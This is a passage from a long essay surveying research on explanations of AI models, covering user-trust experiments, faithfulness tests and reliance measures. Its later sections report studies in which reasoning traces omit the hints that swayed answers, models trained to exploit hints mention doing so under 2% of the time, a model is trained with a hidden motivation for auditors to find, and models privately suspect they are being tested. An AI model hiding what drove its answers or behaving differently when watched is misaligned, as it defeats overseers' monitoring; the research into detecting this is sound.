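The groups had only about ten students each, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% is much less likely to be. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it evidently didn't help. The reasons they gave were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

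The students sensibly looked for the features that matter, but the explanation was wrong about those features. In a small follow-up, six other students could question the model through an interactive version of the explanation method, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are far too few to establish anything, but the result is consistent with the X-ray example, where one well-chosen question about films with a marker and clear lungs would have exposed the rule.

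There was no good model in this experiment, so it can't show whether a bad explanation would have turned the students against one.

### Varying the model and the explanation separately

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) varied how accurate a classifier was and how faithfully its explanations reflected its decisions. Their participants, 286 after exclusions, sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again with the classifier's labels beside them and filled in a questionnaire about trust. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers produced the 3% version by training the best classifier on reversed labels. The labels came with no explanation, with the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, or with four random words highlighted.

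Papenmeier and colleagues checked that the two kinds of highlight really differed. When they cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words, the classifiers gave their original label at least 97% of the time for the faithful highlights, and 72% to 77% of the time for the random ones. The average trust scores were:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
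|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust the most. None of the explanations raised trust at any level of accuracy, not even faithful highlights for the bad classifier. Random highlights somewhat lowered trust in the middling classifier, and faithful highlights lowered trust in the best classifier about as much as random ones did.

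Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often participants changed a correct label to match a mistake by the classifier. With the best classifier, this happened in 36% of the possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. Participants with faithful highlights adopted the classifier's mistakes more often than those without highlights, even though they reported less trust. However, the best classifier made at most about one mistake per participant, and the researchers call this measure ambiguous.

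Participants in this experiment could easily judge accuracy because they had just labelled the same tweets. The radiologist at the third hospital can't judge it as easily. The "bad" classifier's errors were also obvious, whereas the flawed X-ray classifier looks excellent until it is used at a different hospital.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, kept the model fixed and varied only the explanation. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Most saw a good model's estimate, and some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap. The first came from the good model and highlighted areas such as the skin around the eyes. The second came from a different model, trained on pictures whose background brightness revealed the person's age, and often highlighted the wall. The third showed random blobs away from the face.

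People's age guesses were off by 10.0 years on average without help and by 8.4 with the model's estimate alone. With the three heatmaps the errors were 8.0, 8.5 and 8.7 years, which aren't significantly different. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close a guess came to the model's estimate, which is really a measure of reliance, and the faulty heatmaps didn't significantly lower it. The result doesn't rule out a drop of up to about a year and a half with the random heatmaps. Participants rated the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, against 5.4 for the faithful ones. One said that the model did a poor job of finding the face, but that the ages sounded mostly right.

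Here the model was sound and only the explanation was faulty, so ignoring the explanation did no harm. If the heatmap highlighting the wall had been faithful, people who ignored it would have missed a real warning. Highlights on snow did lower trust in the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, but those participants knew some machine learning and only had to judge the classifier, not produce an answer themselves. People may pay less attention to an explanation when they have a guess to make.

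With language models, the explanation is usually prose. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (*Why Would You Suggest That?*, 2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline, with suggestions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some suggestions came with a justification, and the researchers had told the model to make some of the justifications false. When participants rated each response on its own, their trust averaged close to 4 out of 5 and didn't differ significantly between the types of response. When they compared responses side by side, they ranked those with false justifications lower.

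This is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. Sharma and colleagues concede that they only assumed the other justifications were faithful. Participants couldn't see inside the model, so they must have reacted to something in the text, such as irrelevant details. The random words and blobs on a wall were also implausible as well as unfaithful. The bail explanations were unfaithful but plausible, and they fooled most of the people who saw them. Together, the results suggest that people sometimes notice an implausible explanation, especially when they have a better one to compare it with, but not that they can detect unfaithfulness itself.

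### Newer experiments

These experiments are all old for this field, and nobody appears to have repeated the full design of Papenmeier and colleagues with current models. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) still lists the combined effect of explanation quality and model accuracy as future research. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, varied the accuracy of outputs and whether people got an explanation, but not whether the explanation was faithful.

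*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the bail study. Its model predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Since most people pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

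The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but the profiles showed how the similar candidates had actually done in the exam, not what the model predicted for them. This helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

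The people who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender, but 43% of those who saw the least noticed some problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two groups.

An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. Charts of exam scores and grades suggest that the model uses them, and readers guess the rest of its reasoning. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore also depends on what it leads people to believe about the model's reasons, including through what it leaves out.

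### Does a useful explanation have to be faithful?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant when people use a model's advice to decide individual cases. What counts is whether the explanation lets them verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system has to determine whether there is a way through a maze, and it answers yes and draws a path. Anyone can follow the path with a finger. It makes no difference whether the system found the path first or decided "yes" on other grounds and got the path from a different program. (A path that runs into a wall proves less, because there may be another way through.)

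An unfaithful sentence about an X-ray can work in the same way. If the flawed classifier's rationale mentions a blurred opacity in the left lower lobe, the radiologist can look there. If she finds it, she has a reason to suspect pneumonia, whatever the classifier responded to. But she needs the skill to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that one-sided arguments made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers to exam problems that were mostly too hard for them.

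An explanation can also teach someone a task without being faithful to the model, as long as it is true of the task itself. A trainee can learn from the sentence about blurred margins that such opacities suggest pneumonia, whereas a faithful highlight on the marker would teach them something false about the disease. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which incorrect explanations left people worse at recognising architectural styles on their own afterwards.

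But the objection fails when the purpose is to judge the model. Suppose the radiologist checks the written rationale on ten films at her old hospital and finds the opacity every time. She now has ten well-supported diagnoses and a short record of correct outputs. She learns nothing more from the rationales about whether the model will work at the third hospital, because they would have been the same if the model had based all ten outputs on the marker. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and grant that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict whether it will work elsewhere.

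The same distinction helps resolve an apparent conflict in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a language model's explanations as arguments for people to assess, not as reports of its reasoning, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Each claim can be right for a different kind of action. A doctor who has examined the evidence in an argument can act on the diagnosis, but a hospital that buys, repairs or retrains a model because of the same argument is relying on a belief about the model, which may be false.

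Imperfect explanations can still help to predict a model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict what those models will do in other cases. Some explanations are highly misleading, however, meaning that all five of the models making the predictions got the case wrong.

Baer and colleagues tested how much error in an explanation people can tolerate. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI system had sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, but for some participants the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the system's decision on 20 new curves. They were right 69% of the time with correct heatmaps, 62.5% with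 heatmaps that were 85% correct, 54% at 70%, and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The drop from 69% to 62.5% could be chance, but heatmaps that were 70% correct were nearly useless.

Even with correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with how well they predicted the system only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so ratings of worse heatmaps did not indicate how well people had understood the system.

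## How can the trustworthiness of an explanation be tested?

Baer and colleagues' participants could not tell from their own impressions how good a heatmap was, so researchers compare an explanation with the model to test whether it is faithful. Doctors have confirmed the diagnoses in a test set of X-rays, but no dataset records which pixels a classifier used. Schuster and Boge (2025) call this the ground-truth problem in *How can we trust opaque systems?*. Researchers usually get around it by working out what should happen if the explanation is faithful, then checking whether it does. Unfaithful explanations sometimes pass these checks, and faithful ones sometimes fail.

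### Removing what the explanation highlights

If a classifier relies on the highlighted part of a film, covering that part should change the output, and covering everything else should leave the output much as it was. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues turned these two expectations into scores in *ERASER* (2020), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer on input $x$, let $r$ be the highlighted part alone, and let $x \setminus r$ be the input without it. Then

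$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a sufficiency score close to zero.

The invented film from the LIME example, which scored 0.90 intact, can serve again.

| Highlighted part | Output without it | Output with only it visible | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
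|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Lung patch | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Corner and lung patch | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Shoulder | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.65 |

The corner does better than the lung patch on both scores, as it should. Highlighting both does better still, but so would highlighting the entire film. A fair comparison therefore needs highlights of the same size. Papenmeier and colleagues in effect tested sufficiency when they cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words.

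The scores are misleading when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a different classifier outputs 0.90 if it detects a marker or a cloudy lung, and 0.25 if it detects neither. On a film with both, greying out the corner with the marker leaves the output at 0.90, so a highlight on that corner has a comprehensiveness of zero. Yet this classifier would diagnose pneumonia in a healthy patient whose film had a marker. Covering parts in combination would reveal this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, and a film cut into 50 patches has about a thousand trillion combinations.

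A more basic problem is that the altered inputs are unnatural. No film in the training data had a grey square, so if the output changes, the cause may be the square rather than the missing marker. The classifier might even classify a grey square as a metal marker, in which case covering the real one would not change the output. The problem is worse for the sufficiency test, which greys out nearly everything.

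In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues removed the pixels that an explanation highlighted from every training and test image, retrained the network on what was left, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Because the retrained network had already seen many blanked-out pixels, their unfamiliarity could no longer lower its accuracy. Several popular methods were no better at finding important pixels than picking them at random.

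But the retrained network is a different model. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a film were enough to identify the hospital, so a network retrained without markers would probably learn to use another sign of the hospital and stay just as accurate. The test would then give a poor score to a highlight that correctly showed what the original network relied on. Retraining would also be far too slow to repeat after every correction in an interactive system.

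One can instead replace the covered part with something realistic, such as the same corner from a film that never had a marker. This works well once somebody suspects the marker. Testing every part of every film this way requires a second model to generate the replacements, and that model makes mistakes too.

Tests that grey out patches are also somewhat circular, because they favour LIME, which picks its patches by greying them out. Schuster and Boge quote a complaint that developers of explanation methods tend to define the property their own method optimises and then judge other methods by it.

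### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a much cruder check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a heatmap of how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, usually calculated from the network's gradients. The researchers computed a map for a picture using a trained image classifier, replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and computed the map for the same picture again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't depend on what the trained network learned.

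Guided backpropagation, a popular method, makes crisp and attractive maps, but they barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's upper layers. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Maps from plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM did change. In a second check, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

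An explanation can be plausible without containing any information about what a model has learned. For example, a heatmap that traces the outline of a bird seems to show that the classifier relies on the bird, and few people would think to ask whether the map would look the same for a classifier that had learned nothing.

A method that fails this check is useless for judging a model, but passing it means very little. A procedure that turned the weights into arbitrary coloured blobs would pass easily, since different weights would give different blobs. The check tests whether a method can tell a trained classifier from a scrambled one, but the radiologist needs to tell apart two trained classifiers, one that relies on lungs and one that relies on markers.

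### Planting a flaw

Researchers can get something close to an answer key by building the flaw themselves, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they trained a classifier to detect snow. A full version of the test goes like this:

1. Add a cue to the training data that goes with one of the labels, such as a tag in the corner of every picture of one kind.
2. Train a model, then add the cue to new inputs and take it away again, to confirm that the model responds to it.
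3. Train a second model on data without the cue.
4. Explain both models' outputs, and see whether the explanations give the cue away in the first model and only there.

The wolf-and-husky study had no second, clean model, so it couldn't test whether explanations raise false alarms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation on flawed and clean models. The explanations worked badly when the person reading them didn't already know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was something like a blurred background. Highlights also sometimes suggested that a clean model relied on the cue, which could lead the radiologist to reject a sound classifier.

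The same approach now extends to language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that had acquired hidden behaviours through extra training, including backdoors, which are triggers that switch on unusual behaviour. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron before the extra training helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. This requires a copy of the model from before the flaw was introduced, which the buyer of a finished product wouldn't usually have, but in interactive learning the developers could save a copy before every round of corrections.

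A planted flaw is generally stronger and simpler than one that arises by accident. The researchers who plant it also know what it looks like, and may choose one that their method can express. Snow fits neatly into the image patches that LIME highlights, whereas a sepia tint or faint scanner noise does not. So success with a planted flaw is better evidence about similar flaws than about flaws in general.

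### Comparing methods and repeated runs

Explaining the same output twice and comparing the results is much less work. Running LIME again on the same film gives a somewhat different highlight because LIME alters its copies of the film at random. If the corner ranks first in 19 of 20 runs, the radiologist can at least rule out that the highlight is noise, but if it ranks first in only 9, she needs to use more copies in each run.

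Using more copies doesn't remove disagreement between methods. LIME's main rival, SHAP, divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory that gives each feature its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022, after interviewing data scientists who ran into it in their daily work. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If each explanation lists three patches and only the corner is on both lists, agreement is one third.

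Two explanation methods can disagree and both be accurate, because they measure different things. For example, the classifier outputs 0.90 if an image shows a marker, a cloudy lung or both. When both are present, greying out one at a time gives each an importance of zero, because the other is still there. SHAP gives each 0.325, half of the 0.65 that they add together. A radiologist who saw only the zeros would badly misjudge the classifier.

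Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods that have the same goal, and they propose two criteria. *Explanation method robustness* is about one method and comes first. Let $z_i$ be a case, consisting of an input and the model's output for it, and let $X(z_i)$ be the method's explanation of that case. Let $d'$ measure the distance between cases and $d$ the distance between explanations. The method is robust if similar cases get similar explanations and different cases get different ones:

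$$d'(z_i,z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr) < \delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr) > \delta'$$

*Explanatory robustness* is about agreement between methods. Let $\hat X$ be a second method, and let $\phi$ convert its explanations into a form that one can compare with those of the first, for example by turning a list of SHAP values into a heatmap. The two methods should agree about the same case, and should not also agree when they are explaining very different cases:

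$$d\bigl(X(z_i),\phi(\hat X(z_i))\bigr) < \eta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j) > \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),\phi(\hat X(z_j))\bigr) > \eta'$$

Users of the criteria set all the thresholds to suit the context. Versions for whole models compare two models $f$ and $f'$ instead of cases, using a measure of the distance between them.

The second line in each pair is meant to catch methods that give much the same explanation whatever they are explaining. A method that highlighted the middle of every film would be perfectly stable, and two such methods would agree perfectly. Schuster and Boge point out that the scrambled-network results violate this requirement, because a trained and an untrained network are very different models yet got much the same maps. An example from Cynthia Rudin also violates it, since nearly identical heatmaps explained two completely different labels for one picture. Several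 kinds of saliency map violate the first line, because they changed when researchers added a constant to every pixel in a way that left the network's predictions identical.

Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation. They concede that consistent explanations can be wrong, and that existing evidence only links failing the criteria to bad explanations. Nobody has yet shown how well meeting the criteria predicts good explanations.

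Even as necessary conditions they seem too strict. The flawed X-ray classifier relies on the marker in a film of a child and in a film of an elderly man. A faithful highlight would cover the corner both times, and the method would lose marks for giving two very different cases the same explanation. Schuster and Boge allow for some of this with a weaker version of the requirement, in which such coincidences only have to be improbable:

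$$\Pr\bigl[d(X(z_i),X(z_j)) < \Delta \,\big|\, d'(z_i,z_j) > \varepsilon'\bigr] < \lambda$$

But in the invented data for the two old hospitals, 400 of 1,000 films have a marker, so the coincidences would be common. A faithful method looks least robust when a model has one dominant shortcut, which is also when a faithful explanation is most needed.

Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence that an explanation can be trusted when the methods would fail in different ways. LIME and SHAP both usually run the model on altered copies of an input, so a model that behaves differently on those copies than on real inputs can make both give misleading explanations. Agreement between LIME and a method that uses the network's gradients would be more reassuring.

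The requirement that similar models get similar explanations may be the most useful part of the proposal for interactive learning. If a small correction barely changes the classifier but the highlight moves to another part of the film, the radiologist will probably think her correction caused the move.

### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation that tells someone how a model works ought to help them predict it. Simulatability tests measure this directly. Readers predict the model's output on new inputs, some with explanations and some without, and the result is the difference in accuracy between them:

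$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}$$

The measured benefit of an explanation depends heavily on the inputs, so testers should choose ones on which different possible reasons lead to different outputs. For example, the crude version of the flawed classifier outputs "pneumonia" exactly when it detects a marker. Without explanations, a radiologist would sensibly expect it to base its output on the lungs, and would correctly predict its output for 965 of the 1,000 films from the old hospitals. If faithful highlights taught her the real rule, she would predict all 1,000 correctly, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. At the third hospital, where no film has a marker and 80 of 200 show a cloudy lung, she would predict 120 correctly without explanations and all 200 with them, a gain of 40 points.

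Researchers who test an explanation by having readers predict the model's output also have to make sure that the explanation doesn't give the output away. Anyone who reads "there is an opacity, which suggests pneumonia" can predict the output for that X-ray without learning anything about the classifier. One solution is to show explanations only in a practice phase before the test. Another is to explain the output for one input and have readers predict the output for an altered version of that input.

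Hase and Bansal (2020) took such precautions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which tested five explanation methods with people, on text and tabular data, and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and a method that shows similar examples helped people predict how the model would respond to altered inputs. As in Baer and colleagues' later experiment, people's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped.

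When people do badly on this test, it's hard to tell why. The explanation may be unfaithful, or faithful but hard to read, or the reader may not have had enough practice. Using language models as readers makes it easy to test thousands of cases, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used five models this way. But a language model may be able to predict another model's answer without the explanation, which leaves little room for the explanation to help. A result with language models also doesn't show that a person would have understood the explanation.

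### Planting a hint

Reasoning traces need a different test because they don't highlight parts of the input that a researcher could cover up. The usual one is a hint test. A researcher asks a language model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

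Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the approach of adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the answer options in the example questions so that the right answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the cues and justified the cued answer on other grounds.

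Unlike those models, the two tested in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) were trained to reason at length before answering. The tests used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit them, but their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

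In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. In these runs, the rate at which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate was also higher for suggestions from the user (53.9%) than for hints based on consistency (35.5%).

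The 2025 and 2026 results are weak evidence that traces became more faithful, because the studies used different models and different methods for deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a suggestion from the user, two of these classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from how the traces were classified.

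Young also searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. They may, but a keyword search shows only that the hint came up, and a short answer leaves out most of a long trace. Either way, anyone who reads only the answer misses most of the mentions.

### What silence about a hint proves

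Some answers change by chance. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, never choosing the option the hint will later point to. With the hint added, it switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and to one of the other two options on 8. The hint can't explain those 8 switches, an average of 4 per option, so about 4 of the 40 were probably chance too. If 18 traces mention the hint, the estimated share of hint-caused switches that are acknowledged is 18 out of 36, or 50%, instead of 18 out of 40. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction.

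When the corrected rate is still low, the traces are leaving out something that affected the answers, so a monitor who relied on them to find out what influenced the model would often miss it. The low rate doesn't show that the model was trying to hide the hint, because the hint could have affected the answer without ever becoming part of the written reasoning. It also doesn't show that the rest of the trace is false. A trace might accurately record how the model narrowed a chemistry problem to two options, and omit only that the hint led it to choose one of them.

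Generalising from hints to other influences is also risky. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation or a complicated plan may be hard to carry out except in writing. Young describes an argument that, for this sort of reason, traces can remain informative for monitoring even if they don't perfectly match what happens inside the model. Acknowledgement can also depend on the kind of hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1's traces on logic puzzles acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

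A trace that mentions the hint may also fail to show how the hint affected the answer. The model can reject the hint in its trace and still reach the hinted answer through an argument that it would not have found without the hint.

Researchers can also test whether the answer depends on the trace. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then had the models answer. If an answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied a lot from task to task. This is the removal test applied to sentences instead of pixels. It has the same weakness, because models rarely process traces that contain somebody else's mistakes.

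AI agents carry out tasks in many steps using tools, so part of explaining their behavior is establishing what they did, which a log can settle. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) break the user's goal into requirements. At each step, they record whether the agent acts as though a requirement is met and whether anything in the log supports this. Every positive entry must cite a place in the log. An auditor can then see that an agent booked a flight without checking the date, but not why.

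### Turning internal activity into text

If written reasoning leaves things out, one can try to read the model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to translate between these numbers and English. One copy takes an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to recover the activation, producing $\hat h$. Training rewards both for making the two match, and the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

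$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score doesn't make the descriptions true, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looks like English but means something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

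They then edited the descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activity. In about half the attempts, the model ended the poem with something that fitted a mouse. This is stronger evidence than a matching description alone, because it shows that what was described affects what the model writes.

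The descriptions also contain many false statements. Some quote sentences that were never in the text the model had read. Statements about the general theme are right more often than statements about details, and those that recur over several neighbouring words are more reliable than those that appear once. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but they can't check a statement about what the model was planning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and test it by other means.

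In one case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before the tool replied, and a separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this.

The planted-flaw test gives the best idea of how useful these readouts are. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor had to find that motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the readouts and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model.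 The readouts helped a lot, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

The readouts also picked up things that the models never wrote. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the readouts contained signs in 16% of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these suspicions directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the figures fell when they made the test scenarios more realistic, as one would expect if the readouts were picking up something real.

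Running such a tool takes a lot of compute because it writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads, but the need for it is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has accordingly shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that should produce results within 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly instead of relying on what a model writes.

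## How can we measure whether someone's trust is justified?

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still leave readers trusting a bad model, so researchers also have to measure readers' trust. Asking people how much they trust the model is the easiest way, but their answers often don't match what they do.

### Asking people and watching them

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with a model's advice. Half of them also saw LIME highlights of the words that influenced the model. Afterwards, everyone rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them. But when participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, those who saw highlights took the advice 38.9% of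 the time, compared with 29.6% for the others. This difference in behaviour was only borderline significant, but the trust ratings showed no corresponding increase.

Other studies also find that people's attitudes toward a system only partly match how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), what people said about relying on a system accounted for 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the problem back to a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system made people's confidence in it more accurate but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues list other influences on reliance, including time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgment.

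It is unclear what a trust rating measures. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people saw a model's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each prediction, they rated their trust in it, rated its trustworthiness and estimated its accuracy. Participants hardly distinguished between the three, so a "trust" score may largely be a guess about accuracy. Nobody knows, either, what trust score on a seven-point scale would be right for a model that is correct 80% of the time.

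Behaviour isn't a perfect measure of trust either. A radiologist who is forty films behind accepts outputs that she doubts, and researchers would learn of her doubt only by asking her. Still, a big advantage of measuring behaviour is that researchers can compare each decision with the right answer.

### Dependence and something to lose

Since trust requires risk, an experiment can measure it only if participants depend on the model and have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues applied both conditions to the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark. They asked whether each task takes a person real effort and whether a mistake would have bad consequences. They judged effort by the length of the text. Only two or three datasets qualified, including one in which the reader must determine from a long clinical trial article whether a treatment had a significant effect. Length is a crude measure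 of dependence, and Jacovi and colleagues grant that even an easy task may call for trust if the stakes are high.

The hotel-review experiment meets the first condition much better than the second. Participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, so they needed help. But each correct answer earned them only 12 cents on top of a €5.83 payment, so even someone who got all 16 wrong would have missed out on less than two euros.

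Schemmer and colleagues also picked the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time, although the model was 86% accurate on the full test, because they needed enough wrong advice to study. Someone who accepted nearly all the advice would therefore have done badly in the experiment but well with the same model in ordinary use. Researchers who choose cases this way can learn how people respond to right and wrong advice, but not whether their overall level of trust suits the model.

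### One hundred decisions

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 films. For each film, they write down an answer, see a classifier's advice, and give a final answer. One is cautious about changing her mind, and the other accepts advice readily.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cautious radiologist | Accepting radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | 2 |
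| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

Each radiologist was right on 70 films at first, and the classifier was right on 80. Each radiologist disagreed with the classifier on 30 films, and the classifier was right on 20 of those.

The simplest measures don depend on whether the advice was correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement rate as the share of all final answers that match the advice, and the switch rate as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. Other measures do depend on correctness. Overreliance is most commonly measured as the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, and underreliance as the share of correct advice that the person rejects.

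Schemmer and colleagues count only the films on which the person and the model first disagreed. If a radiologist and a classifier both say "pneumonia" from the start, her final answer doesn't reveal whether she relied on it or on herself. Their two ratios are

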